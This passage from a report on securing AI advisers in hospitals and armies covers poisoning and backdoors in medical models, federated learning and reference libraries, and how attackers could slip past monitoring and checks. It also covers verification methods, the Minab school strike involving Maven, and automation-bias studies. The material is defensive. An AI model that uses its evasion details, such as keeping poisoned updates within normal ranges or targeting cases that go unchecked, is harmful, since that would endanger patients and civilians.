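Even the first row needs some caution. For its figure on vision transformers, a type of image model, the paper cites work from 2018, before such models existed. For its figure on models that several institutions train together, it cites a study of ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers didn't attack any hospital systems themselves. Their general warning is reasonable, since count mattered more than percentage in several independent experiments. But a hospital shouldn't put "250 images" into a risk assessment as if someone had measured it on scans.

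The paper's explanation of why an attack could stay hidden doesn't depend on these numbers. To notice that the pneumonia detector in its scenario was failing certain groups, someone would have to compare the detector's readings with later diagnoses for thousands of patients, preferably across several hospitals. American and European privacy laws allow this analysis under conditions such as an ethics board's approval or the removal of names, but many hospitals avoid it for fear of breaking the rules. Abtahi and colleagues call these "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", so a hospital that arranges the approvals in advance can do the checks.

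Shared training makes the source even harder to find. In federated learning, hospitals train a common model without pooling their records:

1. A coordinator sends every hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the changes to the weights.
3. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the new model.

If 50 hospitals train a shared model on 20,000 records each and one of them adds 250 false records, these make up 0.025% of the total. The coordinator receives each hospital's changes to the model but never sees the records. It can discard changes that look unusual, but an attacker can keep the poisoned changes within the normal range. When the shared model starts to fail, every hospital has the fault and none can inspect the others' data. If the coordinator keeps each hospital's changes, investigators can later rebuild the model, leaving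 out one hospital at a time, until the fault disappears. This takes a lot of computing, and keeping the changes weakens the privacy that the arrangement was meant to protect.

A hospital that builds its own model instead of buying one still faces the risk that an insider will add false scans to the training data, and it probably has fewer security specialists than a supplier.

### What a buyer can check

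A hospital first needs an inventory of the AI it is running. Guidance that cybersecurity agencies from eight countries published in March 2026 divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, and is meant to inform the questions buyers ask vendors, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. For the oncologist's adviser, the inventory would name the base model and its maker, the fine-tuning data, the reference library, and the date of each version. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) argues that such lists should cover every kind of data in the chain, not just training data. An inventory doesn't show whether anything on it has been compromised, and it misses whatever the supplier doesn't know or won't disclose. It is useful when a dataset turns out to have been poisoned,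 because the hospital can look up which of its advisers were trained on it.

A supplier can sign the hash of a model file so that the hospital's computer can check the signature each time it loads the model. The check detects changes an intruder makes to the weights on the way to the hospital or on its server. It misses anything that was already in the file when the supplier signed it. In the SolarWinds attack, which Abtahi and colleagues cite as a precedent, intruders corrupted a software company's build process, and thousands of customers received the corrupted software from a supplier they trusted. A hospital that rents a model over the internet never holds the file, so it can only ask the supplier to commit to a fixed version in the contract and announce changes.

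**Staged updates.** Artsi and colleagues describe how hospitals can introduce a new version of a model gradually. The new version first runs in the background on real cases, so staff can compare its answers with the old version's before doctors see any of them. It then goes to a small group of users, and software switches back to the old version if results get worse. This catches clumsy tampering and ordinary faults, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear during testing. Switching back also doesn't help if the old version had the same backdoor. The hospital has to keep the old version working, which a supplier of rented models may not allow.

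**Acceptance tests on local cases.** Before going live, the hospital runs the adviser on past cases with known outcomes that it has never given to the supplier. The supplier can't tune the model to these cases, and they reflect the hospital's own patients and scanners. They may also contain an everyday trigger, such as the hospital's name, that no public benchmark would include. But the tests are likely to miss rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in 1 case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of including it. Testers should also run each case more than once, because the backdoored agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment often needed several tries to misbehave. For topics where an error could kill, they should add open-ended questions, because multiple-choice scores did not reveal the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' models.

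**Comparing models from different makers.** Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models from different makers side by side and investigating their disagreements. An attacker who poisoned one model would probably not have poisoned the rest. But disagreement is common even without an attack. The researchers estimate that even expert radiologists differ on 3% to 5% of cases. If two models differ as often, and a backdoor affects 1 case in 10,000, staff would have to review several hundred harmless disagreements to find one caused by the backdoor. It is more practical to look for patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. Comparing models misses errors they share, for instance because they learned from the same poisoned web pages.

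### Controlling the reference library

Many AI medical advisers use retrieval, in which a program searches a library for passages related to the doctor's question and adds them to the model's input. The library is often the easiest part of the system to corrupt, because a false entry takes effect as soon as the search finds it, without any retraining. It is also the easiest to repair, because an editor can delete the entry.

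*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared three fairly small open models on health questions. With helpful documents and neutrally worded questions, they scored between 91% and 93%. With harmful documents, they scored between 58% and 64%, far below their scores with no documents.

A false entry can look ordinary. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example based on a normal chest X-ray report. The original reports no acute problem in the heart or lungs, while the altered version reports a mild one, with a slightly enlarged heart and slightly prominent blood vessels. A radiologist reading the altered report without the image would have no reason to doubt it.

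The hospital should decide who may edit the library and require a second person to approve each change. Every entry needs a recorded source and date, and the program should reject entries without a valid signature. The program should also show which passages it used for each answer, so that the oncologist can read them in the guideline. Keeping old versions of the library lets investigators find out which answers relied on a bad entry.

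These controls stop outsiders and careless staff, but not two editors who share a motive. The approvals at Practice Fusion came from the people who were supposed to protect the doctor. The controls also don't catch a fraudulent study that a real journal has published, and an entry with a perfect record can still go out of date. If the adviser searches the open web, the hospital has no library to control and can at most restrict the search to a list of trusted sites.

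### Military models

Armies and hospitals buy from some of the same companies, and some official advice covers both. The US National Security Agency addressed its May 2025 guidance on AI data to civilian and defence agencies and to operators of critical infrastructure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). But armies have three problems that hospitals mostly don't.

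The public web contains little about how a particular enemy hides its launchers, so an army that wants a useful AI adviser has to fine-tune it on classified reports and images. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data about war is scarce and that deception skews it. An enemy can corrupt the training data without breaking in, by leaving the same decoys in the open for months. If analysts label them as launchers, the army trains its own model to mistake decoys for launchers. A few hundred bad examples may be enough to corrupt the model, so the army should keep images whose content someone confirmed on the ground separate from those that rest on an analyst's opinion, and test the model on the confirmed ones. Secrecy, like privacy law in hospitals, also means that few people can examine the data. The supplier's engineers, who understand the model best, may not have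 the clearance to do so.

A captured drone or field computer with a model on board gives the enemy a copy to experiment on. The enemy can test thousands of decoys on it and build one that fools it, without poisoning any data. Encrypting the weights helps protect them while the machine is off, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. After a loss, the army should assume that the enemy knows the model's weaknesses, and should replace the model in every unit that uses it. It should wipe any machine it recovers before reconnecting it, because the enemy may have altered the software that checks the model's signature.

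Armies depend on commercial suppliers and usually can't inspect their training data, which may include web pages the enemy wrote. They can also lose a supplier suddenly, as the Pentagon did when it ordered contractors to remove Claude. An army that replaces a model in a hurry is likely to shorten the acceptance test when it most needs a thorough one. Keeping a second model tested and ready would avoid this, provided the inventory shows that the two models weren't built from the same base model. CSET also recommends regularly certifying units that use AI advisers, and a change of model would be a natural time to recertify them.

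## Checking a recommendation before acting on it

Some bad advice will get past every signature, filter and acceptance test, and then only the doctor or commander who receives it can catch it. How easily they can do that depends a lot on how specific the advice is. If lung software reports "high suspicion of cancer", a radiologist has to read the whole scan again to check it. But a report of an 8 mm growth in the right lung, on slice 112, that was absent from the March 2025 scan can be checked within a minute by comparing two images.

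A recommendation is verifiable when:

- it makes a specific claim that could turn out to be false
- it points to evidence that the user can open, such as the slice, the guideline paragraph or the original photograph
- it gives the date of that evidence and the uncertainty of the conclusion
- the user can check it by a route that doesn't pass through the same adviser

The reviewer has to check the date of the evidence itself, ideally from a signed time-stamp, because a report written this morning can rest on a photograph taken ten years ago. The reviewer should also view the evidence separately from the AI program, for example by opening the scan from the archive in another viewer, because a corrupt program that draws a false mark can also display a false slice to match.

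### Why an explanation is not a check

Many AI advisers come with an explanation of their advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes two ways of providing one. Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a person to follow directly. For large neural networks, developers usually add a second program that estimates afterwards how much each input contributed to the answer. This estimate can misdescribe what the model did. In one study Hildt discusses, three networks each sorted brain scans by stage of Alzheimer's disease with more than 82% accuracy. The explaining program highlighted partly different brain areas for each network, and a neurologist might have found any of the three maps convincing.

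In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI adviser's explanations affect doctors' decisions. The adviser recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten factors that most raised or lowered each dose. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases three times, at least a week apart, with more help each time. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

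| Help given | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| The AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| The AI's dose and its explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation raised clinicians' confidence, but they were only slightly more accurate with it than with the dose alone, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, since they had seen the cases before.

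In ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but scrambled its explanation, pairing factors with the wrong effects. Experts confirmed that the scrambled explanations made no medical sense, and nobody warned the clinicians. The false explanations reduced and sometimes reversed the benefit of the AI's help, even though the doses were as good as before. The effect was strongest for the four junior clinicians, who had the most to gain from the advice. The benefit was measured with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so it isn't clear whether the explanations led clinicians to choose bad doses or put them off good ones. The experiment was also very small.

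The way He and colleagues improved their genuine explanations could also hide a model's bad reasoning from doctors. Early versions often gave medically implausible reasons, so specialists wrote rules that the explanations had to obey. The share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules constrained only the explaining program, not the model that picks the dose. If that model picks a dose for a bad reason, the explaining program may now give a sensible reason instead, and the doctor loses a warning sign.

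*In Search of Verifiability*, by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify, and that most explanations don't. For example, if a program draws its route through a maze, anyone can follow the line to the exit and see that it works, without knowing how the program found it. A list of the corridors that most influenced the program would also be an explanation, but nobody could use it to check the route.

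Parts of the insulin explanations pass this test. In one case, the hospital had cut a patient's lunchtime dose from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8. An early version of the explanation counted this as a reason to give less insulin. A doctor could look up both readings and see that they were a reason to give more. But a doctor can't check how much the patient's age lowered the dose, because that weight exists only inside the model.

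Hildt lists other uses for explanations, including detecting bias, building trust and helping patients give informed consent, but adds that there is little data on whether explanations achieve these things. Explanations probably do help developers find faults in a model. But if the AI may be compromised, making users trust it more is itself a risk. CSET warns that language models can make up justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

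Fok and Weld also argue that many tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. CSET's example is "What will the enemy do?", a question nobody can answer with certainty. An officer can't verify in advance that an attack will come on Tuesday, but can at least test the forecast's premises, for instance by checking that the bridge the attack would need is still standing.

### The checks available

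| Check | Example | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the source | Reading the guideline paragraph that the adviser cites | Invented or misquoted evidence, old dates | A source that is itself false |
| Rule or calculation | Comparing a dose with the limit for weak kidneys | Forbidden or impossible values | Bad judgement within the limits, false inputs |
| Calibrated confidence with abstention | Software that gives no reading when its score is low | Cases that the model finds hard | Confident errors, tampering |
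| Fresh observation | A new blood test or drone flight | Outdated, altered or swapped data | A decoy that also fools the new sensor |
| Second person | A radiologist who reads the scan unaided | Slips and oversights | Errors in data that both people use |
| Second model | A model from another maker | Faults peculiar to one model | Errors in shared training data or input |

Opening the cited source is usually the check that takes the least effort, but the user has to read the passage itself, because a language model can cite a real guideline for something the guideline doesn't contain.

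A model's confidence scores are calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases it scores at 90%, and likewise for other scores. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The hospital lets it abstain on the 100 scans with the lowest scores, and radiologists read those without it. If these 100 include 30 of the errors, the other 900 contain 20, an error rate of 2.2%. The score helps staff decide which cases to check most carefully, but it isn't verification in the sense used here because it comes from the adviser. It also offers little protection against an altered scan or an outdated record, because a model can read false data correctly and with high confidence.

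A fresh observation is the strongest check on data, since it replaces the data. It can also carry the most risk. A second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and a drone over the woods may warn the enemy. Staff should choose the check that suits the error they fear. If the kidney result in a patient's record is two years old, a second doctor who reads the same record will probably repeat the first one's mistake, while a new blood test will correct it.

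### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time, and in an emergency or a battle the delay can kill. A simple rule compares what a check is likely to save with what it costs:

> check if p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and C is the loss caused by doing the check, including any from delay. L and C must be in the same unit, such as money or expected harm to patients.

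Suppose the adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, the check finds 80% of errors, a missed error costs 100 and the check costs 1. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6, which is more than the check costs, so the check is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the error rate were below 1.25% or the check found fewer than half of the errors.

Checks also reject some good advice, and C should include the resulting loss. If this check wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations, and each of these errors causes a loss of 10, C rises by 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 to 1.49, which is still slightly below 1.6.

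A past average is a poor estimate of p when an attacker selects the cases. If an intruder alters one recommendation in 10,000, the average error rate rises only to about 2.01%, but on the altered case p is close to 1 and the expected saving from a check is about 80. An intruder who knows the rule can also look for cases that staff won't check. For example, a hospital might not double-check routine scans of healthy people because the adviser gets only 0.5% of them wrong, which makes the expected saving 0.4. An intruder would then be least likely to be caught altering those scans. The intruder can also lower d by choosing errors that the usual check doesn't find.

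Staff can check every decision where an error could kill and somebody might want that error. For the rest, they can check a random sample, which an attacker can't predict. If they check 10% of routine cases and the check finds 80% of errors, each altered case has an 8% chance of discovery. Staff would have an 81% chance of finding at least one of 20 altered cases. An attacker who needs to alter only one case would still escape detection 92% of the time, so random checks do little to protect a single patient or building.

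### When two checkers make the same mistake

The value of d depends on whether the check shares a weakness with the advice. If two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400.

Suppose two advisers are each wrong in 5% of cases, and 40% of each adviser's errors have a shared cause, such as the same outdated record. The shared cause makes both wrong in 2% of cases. Each also makes separate errors in about 3% of cases, and these coincide about 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. Both are therefore wrong in about 2.1% of cases, or one in 48, which is more than eight times as often as if their errors were independent. Checking the first adviser against the second would then catch only 58% of the first's errors, instead of 95%.

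Staff can measure this overlap in errors on old cases with known outcomes. In 1,000 such cases, two independent advisers would both be wrong two or three times, while the pair whose errors share a cause would both be wrong about 21 times. These figures cover only ordinary errors. If an attacker corrupts a record that both advisers use, they may agree on the wrong answer every time.

Hildt describes software at Copenhagen's emergency call centre that listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a probable cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial, the software missed fewer patients than the dispatchers did, but the dispatchers also missed the patients it missed, probably because both had only the call to go on. Another listener would probably have missed those patients too, whereas asking the caller to check whether the patient's chest was moving would have produced new information.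 The alerts didn't significantly raise the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, perhaps because they came without reasons and many were false alarms. An alert that quoted the caller's words about the patient's breathing would have given the dispatcher something to ask about.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures, and there is no final count.

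The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures that dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016.

The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not published by late October. They said military databases still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the investigation, adds that a commercial satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. An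 analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems.

Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command trusted these recommendations too much, and that some expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. It didn't flag the school. Palantir, Maven's supplier, told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

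Three of CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different systems, only one of which had warnings, but this isn't clear from the public reports.

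Another missing safeguard was an assessment of the site by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Erfan reports that Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Just Security reports that officers produced the coordinates from the old data without comparing it with current pictures.

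The checking rule makes that omission hard to defend. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 entries on the list was wrong in this way, and that comparing an old picture with a new one would reveal 80% of such errors. An hour-long check is then justified if the loss it might prevent is worse than the loss of 1,250 hours of an analyst's work, and the loss of a school full of children is far worse than that. Checking 1,000 sites would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour day. Erfan reports that the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, which left staff little time. But analysts could have checked the sites earlier, because buildings don't move, and the Minab entry had been wrong for years before the order.

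Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. These findings fit Bloomberg's account that the missiles accurately hit a wrongly labelled building, but they don't show that the planners knew it was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

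The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit.

### The dispute over AI's part

In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. By contrast, according to the headline of Erfan's article, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article itself lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside overreliance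 on AI.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Bloomberg describes Maven as informing a human decision and doesn't report that it ordered the strike. Its sources say that Maven passed on a wrong label and that people trusted the result. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that, across the war as a whole, the systems mostly worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

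Semafor adds that reviewers who had the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Ten reviewers who all read the same database entry would probably have approved it. Adding more human approvals doesn't remove a common-cause error like this.

On the public evidence, Minab is a case of outdated data and weak checking. None of these accounts reports tampering, a poisoned model or Iranian deception. The case still matters for security, because an enemy who planted a false entry in the same database would have faced the same weak checks.

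The unpublished findings could change this picture. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command has held it since. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

### Using Maven to check the intelligence

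After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies, and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also brought in more public information and tightened its review of planned targets.

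The new review's independence depends first on the data it uses. If Maven rereads the database entry that produced the target, it will find the same label. For that kind of error, d is close to zero, so the check is nearly worthless however great the possible loss. If Maven compares the entry with a recent satellite picture or a school's own web page, it uses evidence that doesn't come from the entry. That would probably have been enough at Minab, since Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information showed a school there. The new sources of data may therefore contribute more to the review's independence than the AI that reads them.

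Even with separate data, Maven would both propose and review targets. A model that mistakes a playground for a parade ground could make the same mistake at both stages, and an intruder who corrupts Maven could influence both. Using a reviewing model from another maker, running on separate computers, would reduce both risks, though the army would have to maintain two systems.

An enemy can also exploit the review's use of public information, because anyone can put up a web page that calls a naval base a clinic. Allowing the review to hold or remove targets, but never add them, limits the damage. Planted text could then keep a real base from being attacked or leave a wrong target on the list, but it couldn't add a new one, such as a school. An army at war would consider wrongly sparing an enemy base a serious problem, so its analysts would need a way to overrule the review with fresh evidence.

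People's habits may also weaken the remedy. Some staff trusted Maven to flag bad intelligence before it had that function. Now that it does, an unflagged target will probably look safer than it is. CNN's sources also describe officials ignoring warnings, and more warnings won't help if that continues. No public figures show how many targets the new review has held back, how many of its flags were correct, or how often analysts overrode them.

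Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. This limit is good for security, because an intruder in Maven could otherwise rewrite records that every command uses. But a flag that stays inside Maven doesn't help other planners, just as the analyst's correct note of 2019 didn't help them because it was in the wrong system. Another command working from the main database could still see the school listed as a military facility. To prevent that, a named person has to receive each flag and either correct the entry or confirm it with new evidence. Until then, every system that uses the entry has to keep the target on hold.

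## Arranging the human's part so that wrong advice is caught

Central Command's new flags in Maven will help only if the officers who see them look again. Researchers have measured how often people reject wrong advice when nobody is trying to persuade them, and have tried several ways to raise that rate. Most participants were doctors working through written cases or stored scans with no patient waiting, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

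### How often people follow wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the readers a reason to trust the software, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of this kind, gives the results by experience:

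| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so such losses would be rarer in practice, though readers who saw fewer errors might also be less alert to them. The comparison is also between wrong suggestions and right ones, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave, and some readers would have misjudged those 12 mammograms unaided.

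A trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in *JAMA* measured clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from nine written cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that, compared with working without AI, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model that explained its predictions and 11.3 points lower with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased model's explanations showed that it relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but this did not restore the clinicians' accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

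A smaller study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), shows how much the baseline matters. In it, 13 family doctors in Madrid saw 260 simulated patients. In cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who had the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. The difference could be chance, and without the second group, the whole 56.9% would have looked like the AI's effect.

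Even after a course on AI, physicians still seem to be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the three altered cases was probably larger than this average. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so the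 result can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without AI.

Outside a trial, doctors see what happens to their patients, which should eventually expose a bad adviser. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

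| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for the "barely sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels also saw little of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, which made the drug seem to work. Only the seven untreated patients in that group could show that people recovered just as often without it.

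Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had warned them that the AI was unproven, and their profession trains them to follow protocols. These reasons justify their choices of whom to treat better than they justify their ratings, because by then the physicians had seen 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability did not measurably affect how closely they followed it, so a hospital probably can't identify the doctors most likely to follow wrong advice by asking how much they trust the software.

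### Bias towards machines, or ordinary deference

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling results like Qazi's automation bias. They argue that wrong information makes diagnosis worse whoever supplies it, and that such trials show only this general effect, not a particular weakness for advice from machines. The trial in Pakistan can't test their argument, since all of its wrong advice came from ChatGPT. An earlier version of the drug experiment gives the argument some support, because members of the public made the same mistakes with the labels even though the researchers hadn't described the labels as the work of an AI.

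To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to give doctors the same wrong advice and vary only its stated source. They would tell one randomly chosen group that the advice comes from an AI and another that it comes from a colleague with the same record of accuracy, while a third group gets no advice. If doctors follow the wrong advice more often when they think it comes from an AI, they have a bias towards machines. If the advice causes as many errors whichever source is given, Zwaan and her co-authors are right.

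Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran most of this experiment but did not include a group that received no advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, and the researchers randomly labelled it as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of each physician's eight cases. Wrong advice cut accuracy by about 40 points among radiologists and 38 among the others. The label made no significant difference, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI. In a more recent randomised study of internal medicine faculty, described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians also adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate under either label.

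However, when a later experiment used the same X-rays with only correct advice, non-specialists were more accurate if they believed the advice came from an AI (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). They may have been more willing to follow it, which would make them less accurate when the advice was wrong.

On balance, the evidence supports the objection when the advice is an explicit statement. There is less evidence for it when the software fails to flag something (an error of omission). Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The ordinary explanation might still cover this, because a missing mark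 is also information, but testing it would require telling some readers that a human assistant had marked the images in advance.

The dispute makes little difference to the size of the danger, but it changes what a hospital should do. If doctors defer to advice in general, a course about the failings of AI addresses only part of the problem, and a note forged in a colleague's name could do as much harm as a corrupted model. The arrangements below would then be worth applying to human second opinions as well.

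### Judging before seeing the advice

The main argument for making people commit to a judgement first is that a radiologist who has seen the software's mark can't go back to looking at the scan without it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI, 2026) supports this argument. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help, and those who saw its suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a written explanation came with the early suggestion. Apart from this, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

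The best direct comparison of the two orders seems to favour showing clinicians the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American clinicians diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for the study. Clinicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and found only one that compared the two orders.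 Its results also favoured showing the AI's answer first.

These results are compatible, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors. Their AI scored 87% by itself, so seeing its answer first usually meant seeing a good answer. Suppose judging first lowers accuracy by 3 points when the advice is right, roughly the gap in their trial, and raises it by 20 points when the advice is wrong, which is a guess. With an adviser that is wrong in 5% of cases, judging first loses 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points and gains 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it lowers average accuracy. It raises average accuracy only if the adviser is wrong in more than about 13% of cases. But this calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as missing good advice, the gain rises to 10, well above the 2.85 lost. Judging first therefore makes most sense for decisions where an error could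 kill or where somebody has a motive to plant one.

When clinicians judge first, their answers can also bias the AI's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was meant to produce an independent list of diagnoses, but in 48% of a sample of cases its list included all three of the clinician's, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Explicitly telling the AI to disregard the clinician's view didn't always work. The simplest remedy is to run the model in a separate session that never receives the clinician's answer, then show both answers side by side.

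Even when people make their own judgement first, the AI's agreement can reassure them without prompting them to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

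### Critiques, cues and pauses

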